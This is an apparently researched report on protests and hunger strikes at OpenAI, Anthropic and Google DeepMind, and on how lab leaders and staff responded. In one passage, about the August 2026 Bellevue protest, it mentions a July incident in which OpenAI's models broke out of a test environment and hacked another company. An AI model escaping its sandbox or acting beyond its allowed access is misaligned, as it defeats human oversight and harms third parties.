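# How staff and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind responded to protesters at their offices

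## Who protested, where, and what they asked of lab staff

Since May 2023, campaigners have picketed, marched, fasted and chained doors outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of the campaigners believe that the labs are heading towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and that it could kill everyone. Some want a pause in development and others a permanent ban. The labs' chiefs have voiced the same fear. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind both signed a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and protesters have quoted it to them. Protesters have also appealed directly to the labs' staff, whose responses are much harder to establish than the events of the protests.

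OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is led by Sam Altman and has its headquarters in San Francisco's Mission Bay district. Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI executives founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and occupies a building on Howard Street in the same city. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, has its headquarters in Pancras Square, London, and an office in San Francisco. Protesters have also gone to OpenAI's smaller offices in London and Bellevue, near Seattle, and to its lobbying office in Washington, D.C. The Bellevue office opened in March 2026, when OpenAI had about 250 employees in the region, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

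### The groups, and the split over breaking the law

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) traces the name to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. Goldman counts a picket at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels as PauseAI's first protest. PauseAI's own list dates that picket to 23 May and includes two earlier ones, at DeepMind from 19 to 22 May and at OpenAI on 20 May, so the labs were targets from the start.

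PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, held a joint picket at OpenAI in February 2024 with Sam Kirchner, who was campaigning at the time under the name No AGI (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, a former jewellery business owner from Florida, wanted to use civil disobedience, but PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men founded Stop AI that year. PauseAI US gave the same reason for the split in a November 2025 statement, saying its leaders would not let the two men chain themselves to OpenAI's doors or obstruct people leaving. The statement circulated alongside a WIRED report of a threat to OpenAI's staff.

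Lab employees could walk past PauseAI US's protests, but Stop AI set out to block the door. PauseAI US said that its volunteers sign a promise to be nonviolent and obey the law, that it consults the authorities and the building's security, and that it turns away signs with images such as blood. It also assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED described Stop AI as mostly a handful of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Its members included Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a city college for more than 40 years. The group wanted the government to shut OpenAI down immediately. In April 2026, Stop AI said that it had removed both of its founders in 2025.

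A wider range of groups protested in 2026. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, organised marches between lab offices under the name Stop the AI Race. QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, protested at OpenAI over its contract with the Pentagon. In August 2026, climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists launched Irreplaceable, which wanted Congress to regulate AI. These newer groups brought complaints about surveillance, data centres and water that have little to do with extinction, so it is harder to tell which concerns an employee was ignoring when they ignored a protest.

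### The main protests

The 2024 picket was small and polite. VentureBeat reported that the two groups pleaded with OpenAI's engineers to stop working on advanced AI and demanded that the company drop its military clients.

Stop AI's blockades followed. Reichstadter told KQED that the group had blocked OpenAI's doors "from October to February", but the trial notice Stop AI posted begins with a road blockade on Third Street on 12 September 2024, followed by door blockades on Florida Street on 24 September and 21 October. The last and best-known blockade in the series was on Saturday 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed. Reichstadter put a steel chain through the front door handles of OpenAI's headquarters, and others sat down in front of the door. Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported that police arrested three people.

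PauseAI returned to DeepMind in June 2025 for what it calls its biggest protest up to then. It complained that DeepMind had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without keeping its earlier promises about risk assessment. Three people went on hunger strike in September, and The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* covers the strikes in both cities.

In late February 2026 a coalition marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's global organisation, told the crowd outside DeepMind that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down. The only available turnout figure deserves little weight because it comes from *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) on Intelligibberish, an obscure website.

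Days later QuitGPT picketed OpenAI. Local News Matters (2026) described "a crowd" there and Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* "a small throng", so such descriptions are a poor guide to crowd size. The first San Francisco march, on 21 March, went from Anthropic to OpenAI and then Elon Musk's xAI. Futurism reported the march's main demand, that Amodei publicly commit to pausing development. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026), published by the local news site Mission Local, includes Hunter's photographs of a second march in July.

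In August, students occupied OpenAI's Washington office. Later that week, protesters in pink vests, dressed as rogue "AI agents", danced through the lobby of the Bellevue building. They sang about a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. The October rally at OpenAI was one of many across the country, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that an organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke there.

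On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters sat down against the front door of its headquarters. They wanted a ban on AI and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors (Malen, 2026, *Photos*). *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reported that Reichstadter was arrested there. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon also took part. Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic that September and accused AI's leaders of "gambling with our lives".

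| Date | Where | What happened | Turnout, and whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 and 12 February 2024 | DeepMind, London; OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI pickets, the last one jointly with No AGI | Dozens in February 2024 (VentureBeat) |
| September 2024 to 22 February 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop AI blocks a road and then doors | 75 on the event page for the last protest (Stop AI) |
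| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco; DeepMind, London | Hunger strikes | Three strikers (The San Francisco Standard) |
| 28 February 2026 | OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google, London | March by PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others | Up to 500 (Intelligibberish) |
| 3 March 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | QuitGPT picket over the Pentagon contract | "A small throng" (Platformer) |
| 21 March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race march | Nearly 200 (Futurism) |
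| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, San Francisco | Second march between the labs | "Hundreds" (Hunter) |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Washington, D.C. and Bellevue | Student occupation; lobby protest by QuitGPT and local groups | 13 arrests in Washington; no count for Bellevue (GeekWire) |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | "Freeze AI Now" rally, part of Irreplaceable's national walkout | About two dozen (KQED) |
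| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Rally and sit-in on the day of the share offering | More than 100 (KQED, Pho and Malen) |

Most of these figures are reporters' estimates, and none comes from the police or the labs. Trazzi claimed that the March protest was the biggest AI safety protest in American history. The July protest may have been larger, but one reporter's "hundreds" and another's "nearly 200" could easily describe crowds of the same size.

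### What the hunger strikers did and asked

Reichstadter began his hunger strike on 1 September 2025, with a folding chair and a chalkboard near an entrance to Anthropic's building. He told the Standard that he had eaten chicken and pasta the night before and then took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. RealClearBooks' *Inside the AI Resistance* (2026) also gives 1 September as the start. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) refers to the ninth day beside a photograph from 10 September, which suggests he started on the 2nd, unless Zhou was counting completed days. These accounts all give his age as 45. Futurism reports that the fast lasted 30 days, so it ended around the end of the month. He had also fasted for two weeks in Miami in 2022 to press the county's mayor to declare a climate emergency.

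Reichstadter's statement, posted on 3 September, called on Anthropic's "management, directors and employees" to stop their reckless actions immediately and repair the harm already done. It also asked them to do everything in their power to end the race towards more powerful AI and to make sure the public understood the danger. In comments to the Standard, he demanded that the company stop endangering lives, use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiation, and have Amodei explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. On the first day, he had given the guard in the lobby a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. He said he would fast until he got one, and Anthropic had not responded publicly by the time the Standard wrote its article.

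Trazzi began his fast outside DeepMind within the week. He was 29, had studied computer science and AI in Paris and had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, according to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development*. Remmelt (2025) reposted his statement on 6 September in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. It too addressed management, directors and employees, but it ended with a single request for Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so.

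Denys Sheremet fasted alongside Trazzi. The Standard reports that the two men started together, while Sheremet's announcement says he joined a strike that Trazzi had already begun. Trazzi, who had fainted, stopped after about a week on the advice of two doctors, but Sheremet continued.

The San Francisco and London demands were different, though The Standard treated them as much the same. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop at once, whatever its rivals did, which would have meant giving up its business. Trazzi's pledge would have required nothing of DeepMind until every major competitor signed up. An executive could have agreed to it in a sentence, so a refusal or silence is more informative in London than in San Francisco.

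### Why they spoke to employees

In a comment that Remmelt linked to, Trazzi argued that Anthropic might be a good choice for Reichstadter's hunger strike, largely because many of its employees cared about safety. He thought a hunger striker at the entrance would therefore start more arguments among staff there than at another lab, and more still if security removed him. He agreed, though, that Anthropic was the more safety-conscious company and that, at first glance, it made more sense to protest at the most reckless one.

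One of Trazzi's reasons came from the 2024 debate in California's legislature over SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. He believed that the two main pressures on Anthropic over the bill had come from Amazon and from Anthropic's own safety-conscious staff. He also thought Amodei had spoken so often about AI risk that he would look inconsistent if he acted against the striker. A meeting with Anthropic's leaders seemed more likely to him than a meeting at OpenAI, where Stop AI's blockades had already got its members into trouble. He expected a strike at one lab to spread to others, and within days he spread it himself.

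The protesters therefore wanted employees to put pressure on company leaders. That could plausibly work at a company that advertises its safety research, but Trazzi offered only one example and presented it as his own belief. The protesters also never settled on what employees should do. In 2024 they asked engineers to quit, and in 2025 they asked employees to use whatever power they had to stop the race. These requests conflict, because it is easier to oppose the race from inside a company, and each worried researcher who resigns leaves one fewer there to object. Reichstadter seemed to want to settle a question of conscience first. On a video call with Sheremet, he retold the story of Abraham bargaining with God to spare Sodom for the sake of ten righteous people, then said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

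The timing of each protest affected how many staff it could reach. The pickets of February 2024 and March 2026 took place on weekday evenings, as people at OpenAI finished work, and the hunger strikers sat outside day after day. But the February 2025 blockade, the London march and both San Francisco marches fell on Saturdays, when more protesters can come but few employees are there to see them. If protesters and staff had much contact, it was more likely at the small weekday protests.

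### How much anyone knows about the response

Most accounts of private conversations come from the protesters, and the employees in them are usually anonymous. Trazzi, for instance, later wrote that the London strike had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". That may well be true, but he named no employees, and he was replying to someone who doubted that the strike would do any good.

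Journalists have reported brief observations of how staff react. In March 2026, Platformer's reporter watched a handful of people, whom the reporter assumed were employees, going in and out of OpenAI "studiously avoiding eye contact". The companies have rarely commented, and OpenAI did not respond when KQED asked about the Stop AI case in December 2025. Current employees have spoken under their own names even less often, and they have obvious reasons not to when their employer is the target.

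This skews the record towards employees who stopped to talk, especially those who sympathised, because they had a good chance of appearing in a protester's post. Those who thought the protest foolish and went in to work went unrecorded unless a reporter happened to see them.

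## Unanswered letters and official statements

During their hunger strikes in September 2025, Guido Reichstadter wrote to Dario Amodei and Michaël Trazzi wrote to Demis Hassabis. Neither man is known to have received a reply. The closest thing to a reply was a statement DeepMind's communications director gave to a journalist.

### Reichstadter's letter to Amodei

Reichstadter left his handwritten letter at the security desk of Anthropic's building. He told Zhou that he delivered it on 2 September, but The San Francisco Standard reports that he did so on the first day of the protest, which it dates to 1 September. The 2nd seems more likely because the 1st was Labor Day, a US public holiday.

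The two accounts of what Reichstadter asked for also differ, and he is the source of both. The Standard mentions only a request for a meeting about the technology's dangers. In Zhou's fuller version, Reichstadter first asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to stop the global race. If Amodei was unwilling, Reichstadter wanted him to "meet with me face-to-face as a human being" and explain why he felt he had the right to put society in danger. Reichstadter described the same two options to Wilkins in the Futurism article *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*: "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation."

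This makes Reichstadter's position more flexible than his public statement, in which he told Anthropic to stop and offered no alternative. Anthropic had just raised about $13 billion from investors, according to Wilkins, and was unlikely to shut down because of a letter. Talking to Reichstadter would have taken Amodei perhaps an hour. It might have been unpleasant, and Reichstadter would presumably have told reporters about it, but it would not have required Anthropic to change anything.

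Anthropic had still not commented publicly by mid-September, and nobody has reported a reply or a meeting during Reichstadter's fast or since. He fasted to get a meeting, so it would be odd for him to keep one quiet.

It is less clear that Amodei personally ignored the letter, because no one has established that it got past the desk. Anthropic certainly knew about the man outside, because Business Insider had asked both Anthropic and DeepMind for comment for *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), which was published by 8 September. Anthropic's lack of any public response to the strike is well documented.

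### Trazzi's letter to Hassabis

Trazzi published his letter and also sent it to Hassabis through an intermediary. He wanted Hassabis to promise publicly that DeepMind would pause AI development if the other major labs did.

He described the pledge in different ways. In the statement that Remmelt reposted, he spoke of halting the *development* of frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. He told Business Insider that his "only ask" was for Hassabis to say he would not *release* any more frontier models if the other labs also stopped. A company could keep the second promise while training increasingly powerful models in private, and those models are a large part of what the protesters fear.

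The conditions also differ. If every lab promises to halt once all the others agree to halt, they must all stop when the last one signs. But if each lab promises to halt only once the others have stopped, they can all carry on indefinitely without breaking their word, because each is waiting for another to go first. Trazzi was probably speaking loosely to a reporter, and the written version is the better guide to what he wanted. It still doesn't specify which companies count as major or who would check that they had stopped.

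None of this prevented Hassabis from answering Trazzi. Trazzi told Business Insider that if enough leaders made the statement publicly, global coordination around a pause would follow, so he saw a promise from Hassabis as only a first step. Hassabis could have endorsed the idea and left the details for later, or said what was wrong with it.

There is no sign that Trazzi heard from Hassabis before ending his fast. Hassabis had not answered the letter when The Verge, a technology news site, reported on the strikes that month.

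### The statement DeepMind gave The Verge

Amanda Carl Pratt, DeepMind's communications director, gave The Verge a statement. She acknowledged that people would hold different views on AI, said DeepMind believed the technology could advance science and improve lives, and described safety and responsible governance as priorities. She did not mention the hunger strikers, the letter or the pledge. Google would not say why Hassabis had not answered.

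Pratt could have sent reporters the same statement in response to almost any criticism of AI. Her remark about different views also fits this dispute poorly. Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so he and Trazzi agreed that the danger was serious. They may have disagreed about whether a lab should offer to stop, but Pratt gave no position on that. The strikers would have learned more from a flat refusal, especially one with a reason. Hassabis might have thought a joint pause was undesirable, or desirable but impossible to arrange, and campaigners would need very different arguments in each case.

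Google's press office knew about the letter once The Verge had asked about it, so a lost letter can't explain why the company still didn't reply. From then on Google was choosing not to answer, whether or not Hassabis had any part in the decision.

Anthropic was more forthcoming a year later, when the criticism came from one of its own researchers, Jacob Coxon. After he resigned in September 2026, a spokesperson said that Anthropic had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen its safeguards.

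That is still a prepared statement, but it lists specific measures that a critic can examine, including one about when to slow down. Coxon had inside knowledge and resigned as Anthropic was approaching a share offering, so the company had stronger reasons to answer him than to answer a man protesting outside its office.

### How the labs answered reporters

Journalists use several phrases to report that a company gave no comment, and each means something different. A company that "did not immediately respond" had sent nothing by the time the article came out, though it may have replied later. "Did not respond" usually suggests that the reporter waited longer. When a company "declined to comment", someone there read the question and refused to answer it.

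Platformer used the second phrase about OpenAI after the QuitGPT picket in March 2026. The IPO-day protest at Anthropic is harder to classify because the San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) contains no comment from Anthropic on the protest and does not mention requesting one. The article does quote the company's website on recursive self-improvement.

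| Date | Event | Outlet | Lab | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes | Business Insider | Anthropic | Did not immediately respond |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes | Business Insider | DeepMind | Did not immediately respond |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes | The Verge | DeepMind | Gave a statement, but Google would not say why Hassabis had not answered |
| December 2025 | Court case over Stop AI's blockades | KQED | OpenAI | Did not respond |
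| March 2026 | QuitGPT picket | Platformer | OpenAI | Did not respond |
| November 2026 | IPO-day rally and sit-in | The San Francisco Focal | Anthropic | No comment printed and no request mentioned |

Excluding the last row, where there may have been no enquiry, Anthropic "did not immediately respond" once. DeepMind also did not immediately respond once, and it gave one statement. OpenAI did not respond on two occasions. None of the three declined to comment altogether, though Google came close when it refused to explain Hassabis's silence.

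Five outcomes are too few to rank the labs by openness, and some of the five are weak evidence. Trazzi began his fast at the end of the first week of September, and Business Insider had published its article by the following Monday. Its reporters may well have sent DeepMind their questions over a weekend, in which case the lack of an immediate answer means little.

OpenAI's silence in March is more telling, because the company was willing to talk about its military work that week. The same edition of Platformer reports that an OpenAI spokesperson had corrected a remark by Sam Altman about deploying the company's models on NATO networks, and that OpenAI had objected publicly to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. OpenAI did not talk to Platformer about the protest against its military work. Platformer counted about three dozen people at the picket, so the company could easily have judged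 it too small to bother with.

The Focal's article is poor evidence about Anthropic because it follows KQED's report of the same protest so closely that it may contain no original reporting. It is also unclear whether OpenAI commented on three later protests: the student occupation in Washington and the lobby protest in Bellevue in August 2026, and the San Francisco rally that October. These gaps should not be counted as refusals to comment.

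### Whether the labs owed the strikers an answer

Reichstadter thought Amodei owed him an explanation because Amodei had admitted the danger but carried on. He told the Standard that Anthropic was building technology "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk", along with the lives of his children and everyone else. On this view, an executive who says nothing to the people he puts at risk is evading them.

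Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, an activist who had kept him company outside Anthropic in 2025, was still making the argument in November 2026 while helping to block the same entrance. In remarks that The San Francisco Focal published, she said the chief executives were "admitting" that their race threatened human extinction.

The argument has some force against Amodei and Hassabis in particular because, unlike an executive who thought the risk imaginary, they could not dismiss the strikers as mistaken. But it does not oblige them to meet privately with every hunger striker. Amodei could meet a duty to explain himself through essays, interviews or testimony, so Reichstadter's insistence on hearing it "to my face" needs some further justification.

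Mikhail Samin, who works on AI risk, doubted that the strikes could succeed. Arguing with Trazzi online during the London strike, he said that a hunger strike can be very powerful if it has a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters and a target who must either give in or look like a villain. He did not think these strikes met that standard, and he said AI companies would not realistically concede such demands just because a few outsiders were fasting. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* wrote that hunger strikers can hope to coerce their target or attract public attention. The commenter thought coercion was clearly out of the question here and attention was unlikely beyond people who already agreed.

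Trazzi replied that Samin's criticism applied mostly to Reichstadter. He said his own request was reasonable given what Hassabis had said about safety, and he thought a company like DeepMind might well grant it. Another participant called the pledge a clever demand, reasoning that the other companies would never agree, so DeepMind would never have to stop and would give up almost nothing, while the campaign would still get a major publicity win. Samin objected that, because the other labs would not halt without an order from the US government, the promise would be useful only for communicating DeepMind's position. He suggested asking the labs to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

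Samin was surely right about Reichstadter's main demand. His case is weaker against the pledge, because Trazzi mostly wanted Hassabis to communicate a position. It also barely addresses whether to reply to the strikers. Samin gave good reasons for a company not to give in, but Amodei and Hassabis could have refused everything the strikers asked for and still written back.

Trazzi also denied that he had ever cast Hassabis as a villain. Samin answered that a hunger strike is the wrong tool for anyone who wants to avoid doing that, since it works by making the target look bad for refusing. A third participant had argued that there was a strong case for calling the heads of AI companies evil, although it fitted Hassabis and Amodei less well than most. This participant accepted Samin's point that a hunger strike is little evidence of an executive's motives, but added that the chief executives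 had not even commented while people were starving themselves, which was at least some public evidence that the executives lacked empathy.

That seems about right as a judgement of how the silence looked. It is much weaker as evidence of what Amodei or Hassabis felt, since lawyers or press officers can tell an executive to say nothing. An acknowledgement that expressed concern for the strikers' health but turned down their demands would have removed most of the bad impression. It might also have encouraged others to fast, though nobody in the exchange made that argument.

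The strikes attracted wider attention, contrary to the prediction that they would not. National and technology outlets covered both, and Trazzi said during his fast that he had given three interviews in 24 hours. Samin had set a higher standard, saying he would change his mind somewhat if the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. The two agreed to look back at the end of the year. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, Trazzi offered Samin a 22-minute documentary as his best account of why he had gone on strike and what the strike had achieved.

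## What happened between employees and protesters at the door

Amodei and Hassabis could leave the hunger strikers' letters unanswered, but their employees had to walk past the strikers to get to work. Most seem to have kept walking. A few stopped to talk, and two of them, outside DeepMind, gave reasons that addressed the strikers' case far more directly than the company's statement to The Verge did. Almost all accounts of these conversations come from the strikers.

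### Employees who walked past

According to Reichstadter, Anthropic's employees averted their eyes as they passed him, while he waved to the building's guards. He named no employees and gave no numbers. He was there day after day and had plenty of time to watch them, but he was also hoping to find ten people of integrity among them. He could easily have seen guilt in the ordinary habit of not looking at a stranger with a sign.

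Other people's accounts of the scene add little about Anthropic's staff. A reporter from The San Francisco Standard visited on a Friday afternoon and described Reichstadter talking to fellow activist Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, but didn't mention any employee stopping. Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*, an extract from a local news report, describes him on the eighth day, hunched in a wheeled walker and drinking a bottle of water that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him.

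Platformer described people averting their eyes at the QuitGPT picket in March 2026. This is the best evidence that employees avoided protesters, because the reporter had no stake in how the employees behaved. But the reporter only assumed that these people worked for OpenAI, and did not name or quote any of them.

The protesters chanted "Quit your job!" and had chalked the same words on the street. One organiser, in a cardboard robot mask, had worked in tech and knew people at the big AI companies. He told the reporter that people like him had come to Silicon Valley to "build tech that makes people free". A chant is hard to answer, and any employee who stopped would have had to defend their career in front of the whole picket. They might also have ended up in a photograph on X, where Trazzi and QuitGPT both posted pictures of the picket. Some may have been nervous too. *Inside the AI Resistance*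 (Morgan, UnHerd, 2026) reports that fears about a former Stop AI member had led to lockdowns at OpenAI the previous November. The employees' averted eyes don't show what they thought of the Pentagon contract.

There is no known record of an engineer answering the gentler plea made at the February 2024 picket, or of any exchange at the 2023 pickets. Stop AI spoke most kindly of lab staff at a vigil in late 2025, where a speaker asked the group to pray for people who work at AI companies and called their lives "sacred and important too". According to Morgan, the vigil took place at San Francisco City Hall, so probably few of those workers heard it.

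The 2026 marches were held on Saturdays, so staff and protesters had little chance to meet. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) described the July march as "goofy and polite", with a marching band and a crowd in the low hundreds, but did not mention meeting any lab employees.

Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) reports that around a hundred people gathered in the rain outside Anthropic's office on a Thursday in November, and that some of them sat against the front door. KQED found one former Anthropic researcher there, Jacob Coxon, but Coxon was with the protesters.

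A person fasting alone on a chair is much easier to approach than a crowd, and another has since appeared outside Anthropic. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that someone using the name Elliot Callender began posting daily updates on a fast there on 23 November 2026. No employee's response has surfaced so far, but the first week included Thanksgiving, when many staff were probably away.

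### Employees who stopped

One Anthropic employee reportedly shared some of Reichstadter's fears, but the account does not identify the employee or specify the fears. The omission matters because Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, shares some of them too, and had already signed a statement warning that advanced AI might kill everyone. It would have been more surprising for an employee to tell Reichstadter that Anthropic should stop, and nobody has reported that happening.

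The London strikers also reported that one DeepMind employee said AI companies would probably not release catastrophic models because of the opportunity cost. Another reportedly thought that AI was more likely than not to cause human extinction, but stayed at DeepMind because it was among the most safety-conscious companies. Neither employee has been identified. It is also unclear whether they worked on safety, on making the models more powerful, or on something else, which matters a great deal to the second employee's argument.

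During the fast, Trazzi also wrote that he was receiving "so much support from all kinds of people on the street", including employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony. He did not say how many employees supported him or what they said or did. Some of the support may have come from people he already knew, since he had friends at the labs.

These accounts name one DeepMind employee, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. According to a participant in an online discussion of the strike, Trazzi had posted on X about conversations with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with Silver, who was "vaguely sympathetic". But this is one person's paraphrase of Trazzi's impression, and Silver does not seem to have described the conversation himself. His sympathy may also have been for Trazzi, who hadn't eaten for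 days, and not for his demand, so it would be unwise to infer from it any view about pausing AI.

The participant who passed this on thought the conversations were already a better result than expected and became more favourable to the strike. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that they had changed any minds. The sceptic said that some people at DeepMind give catastrophe an even higher probability than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is probably the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. The sceptic expected these people to sympathise with a hunger striker but questioned whether they would do anything differently, though the strike might give them a reason to raise the subject with colleagues.

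Trazzi had predicted roughly this for Anthropic, and it may have happened at DeepMind. He later claimed "internal support" in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, which fits, but he did not say that anyone had raised his request with Hassabis.

### The case for working at the most careful lab

The second DeepMind employee's position can sound absurd. Someone who thinks a technology will probably kill everyone would seem to have an excellent reason not to help build it. But the position is coherent if the employee also believes some things that the short account leaves out. Filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

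1. Some company will build superintelligence before long, whether or not this employee helps.
2. The danger is smaller if the companies at the front of the race are careful ones.
3. DeepMind is among the most careful.
4. By working there, the employee reduces the danger more than they increase it, and does more good than they could elsewhere.
5. So the employee should stay.

The reported remark contains only the third premise and the conclusion, but the argument depends most on the fourth premise. Suppose that the employee's efforts to make DeepMind safer lower the chance of extinction by an amount *s*, that their help in the race raises it by *a*, and that in their best alternative job, perhaps at a university or a regulator, they would lower it by *e*. Then they should stay only if *s* − *a* is greater than *e*.

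That comparison does not include the overall chance of extinction. An employee who puts it at 60 per cent and one who puts it at 5 per cent both have to ask what difference they make. So an employee can expect the worst and still turn up for work without contradiction, just as a doctor can reasonably treat a patient who will probably die. DeepMind's being safer than its rivals does not settle the matter either, because even the most careful company can make the race more dangerous by taking part.

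The argument has force for a safety researcher, whose *s* might be substantial because a method for testing or controlling models is most useful to the people who have the most powerful models. If every worried researcher left, the company would still have its computers and its money. A careful company can also take positions that a careless one would not. Sloan quotes a post from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which expects that the company would slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". An Anthropic employee could cite this as a reason to have careful people inside, although the slowdown it describes depends on ways of checking on rivals that don't exist yet.

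The protesters reply that joining the race speeds it up. Each lab's new model gives the others a reason to hurry, and a lab with a good reputation may do more harm this way because it attracts talented people who would refuse to work somewhere reckless. Reichstadter made a similar point about Anthropic when he told Wilkins that its leaders' behaviour, especially how fast they had expanded the company, did not look like that of people rattled by the danger. In the comparison above, the protesters think that *a* is large and that employees have talked themselves into ignoring it.

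Nobody has measured either quantity, but engineers who make models more capable should probably worry most. They contribute directly to *a* and may contribute almost nothing to *s*, so the argument mostly fails for them unless they use their position to press for caution. A safety researcher contributes less to *a*, but probably still something, because customers are more willing to buy a model that behaves well.

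The third premise, that DeepMind was "among the most safety-conscious" AI companies, was also open to dispute. Only three months earlier, PauseAI had accused DeepMind of breaking its safety promises. The phrase compares DeepMind with other AI companies, and the strikers thought all of them were unsafe.

*Why I left Google DeepMind* gives some evidence of how much influence a worried employee has. In it, a former employee describes trying to influence a deal between Google and the Pentagon. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign, and they largely ignored the author's warnings. The author left after Google signed on terms that the author considered weaker than OpenAI's and that included no restrictions against "killer robots or mass AI spying".

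This is a bad result for the theory that conscientious insiders can steer a lab, although the author thinks the insiders' efforts may have made the Pentagon more hesitant. It also concerns a military contract, and managers might take a warning that a model could kill everyone more seriously. Trazzi's belief about staff pressure on Anthropic over SB 1047 supports the theory. But one resignation essay and one outsider's belief are weak evidence for deciding what to do with a career. People who resign in protest are also more likely to have had their advice ignored, and those whose advice a company follows have less reason to write about it.

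The strikers could have pressed hardest on the first premise. It is almost certainly true of any one employee, because DeepMind could replace them. It is less clearly true of all the worried employees together, and it becomes more accurate as more of them accept it, because if staff at each company carry on expecting the others to do the same, they will all be right.

Trazzi's proposed pledge was meant to address this concern. Because the pledge was conditional, DeepMind could have signed it without letting anyone more reckless take the lead. An employee who works there because someone worse would otherwise win has no reason to oppose the pledge and a fairly strong reason to support it. They could have kept the job and asked Hassabis to sign. The safest-lab argument is a decent answer to "Quit your job!", but it doesn't answer Trazzi's request. There is no report of whether he made this point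 to the employee.

### The case that a lab would not release a catastrophic model

The other DeepMind employee relied on commercial self-interest. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative that it rules out. A company that released a catastrophic model would lose all the money it could have made by not doing so. Set out in full, the argument is something like this:

1. AI companies want to go on making money for many years.
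2. A company that released a catastrophic model would lose that future income.
3. It could tell beforehand that the model was catastrophic.
4. It would then hold the model back, even if rivals were about to release something similar.
5. So AI companies will probably not release catastrophic models.

This argument is attractive because it does not depend on anyone's good character. It would apply even to an executive who cared only about the share price, and executives presumably also want to stay alive. It does not require certainty either, because a company with an enormous future to protect should be unwilling to risk it on one product launch. The employee also qualified the claim with "probably".

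The second premise is sound for a disaster that kills the company's customers, but the company's financial loss doesn't include the harm to everyone else. Anthropic is worth $183 billion, according to the headline of the Briefly extract. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of destroying both the company and the human race, the owners' expected loss would be $1.83 billion, so on purely financial grounds they might accept the risk for a launch that was likely to add $3 billion to the company's value. The world's expected loss would be about 80 million lives. Commercial incentives therefore encourage the company to be cautious, but not nearly cautious enough.

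Companies also have a financial reason not to hold a model back, because they lose customers to rivals. If an executive believes another company will release an equally dangerous model next month, delay may seem to cost a lot of money without preventing any harm.

The third premise is weaker still. A company can't respond to a danger that it fails to see, and Reichstadter told Wilkins that none of the companies had a "practical roadmap" for controlling systems more capable than humans. Several companies would also have to judge correctly, because the least careful or most optimistic one sets the level of risk for everyone. Zhou lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among those trying to build AI with human-like intelligence. If each of these five had a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a catastrophic model for a safe one, and their mistakes were independent, there would be about a 23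 per cent chance of at least one getting it wrong. The real figure could be lower, since companies that use similar tests will tend to make the same mistakes, or much higher if the tests are bad.

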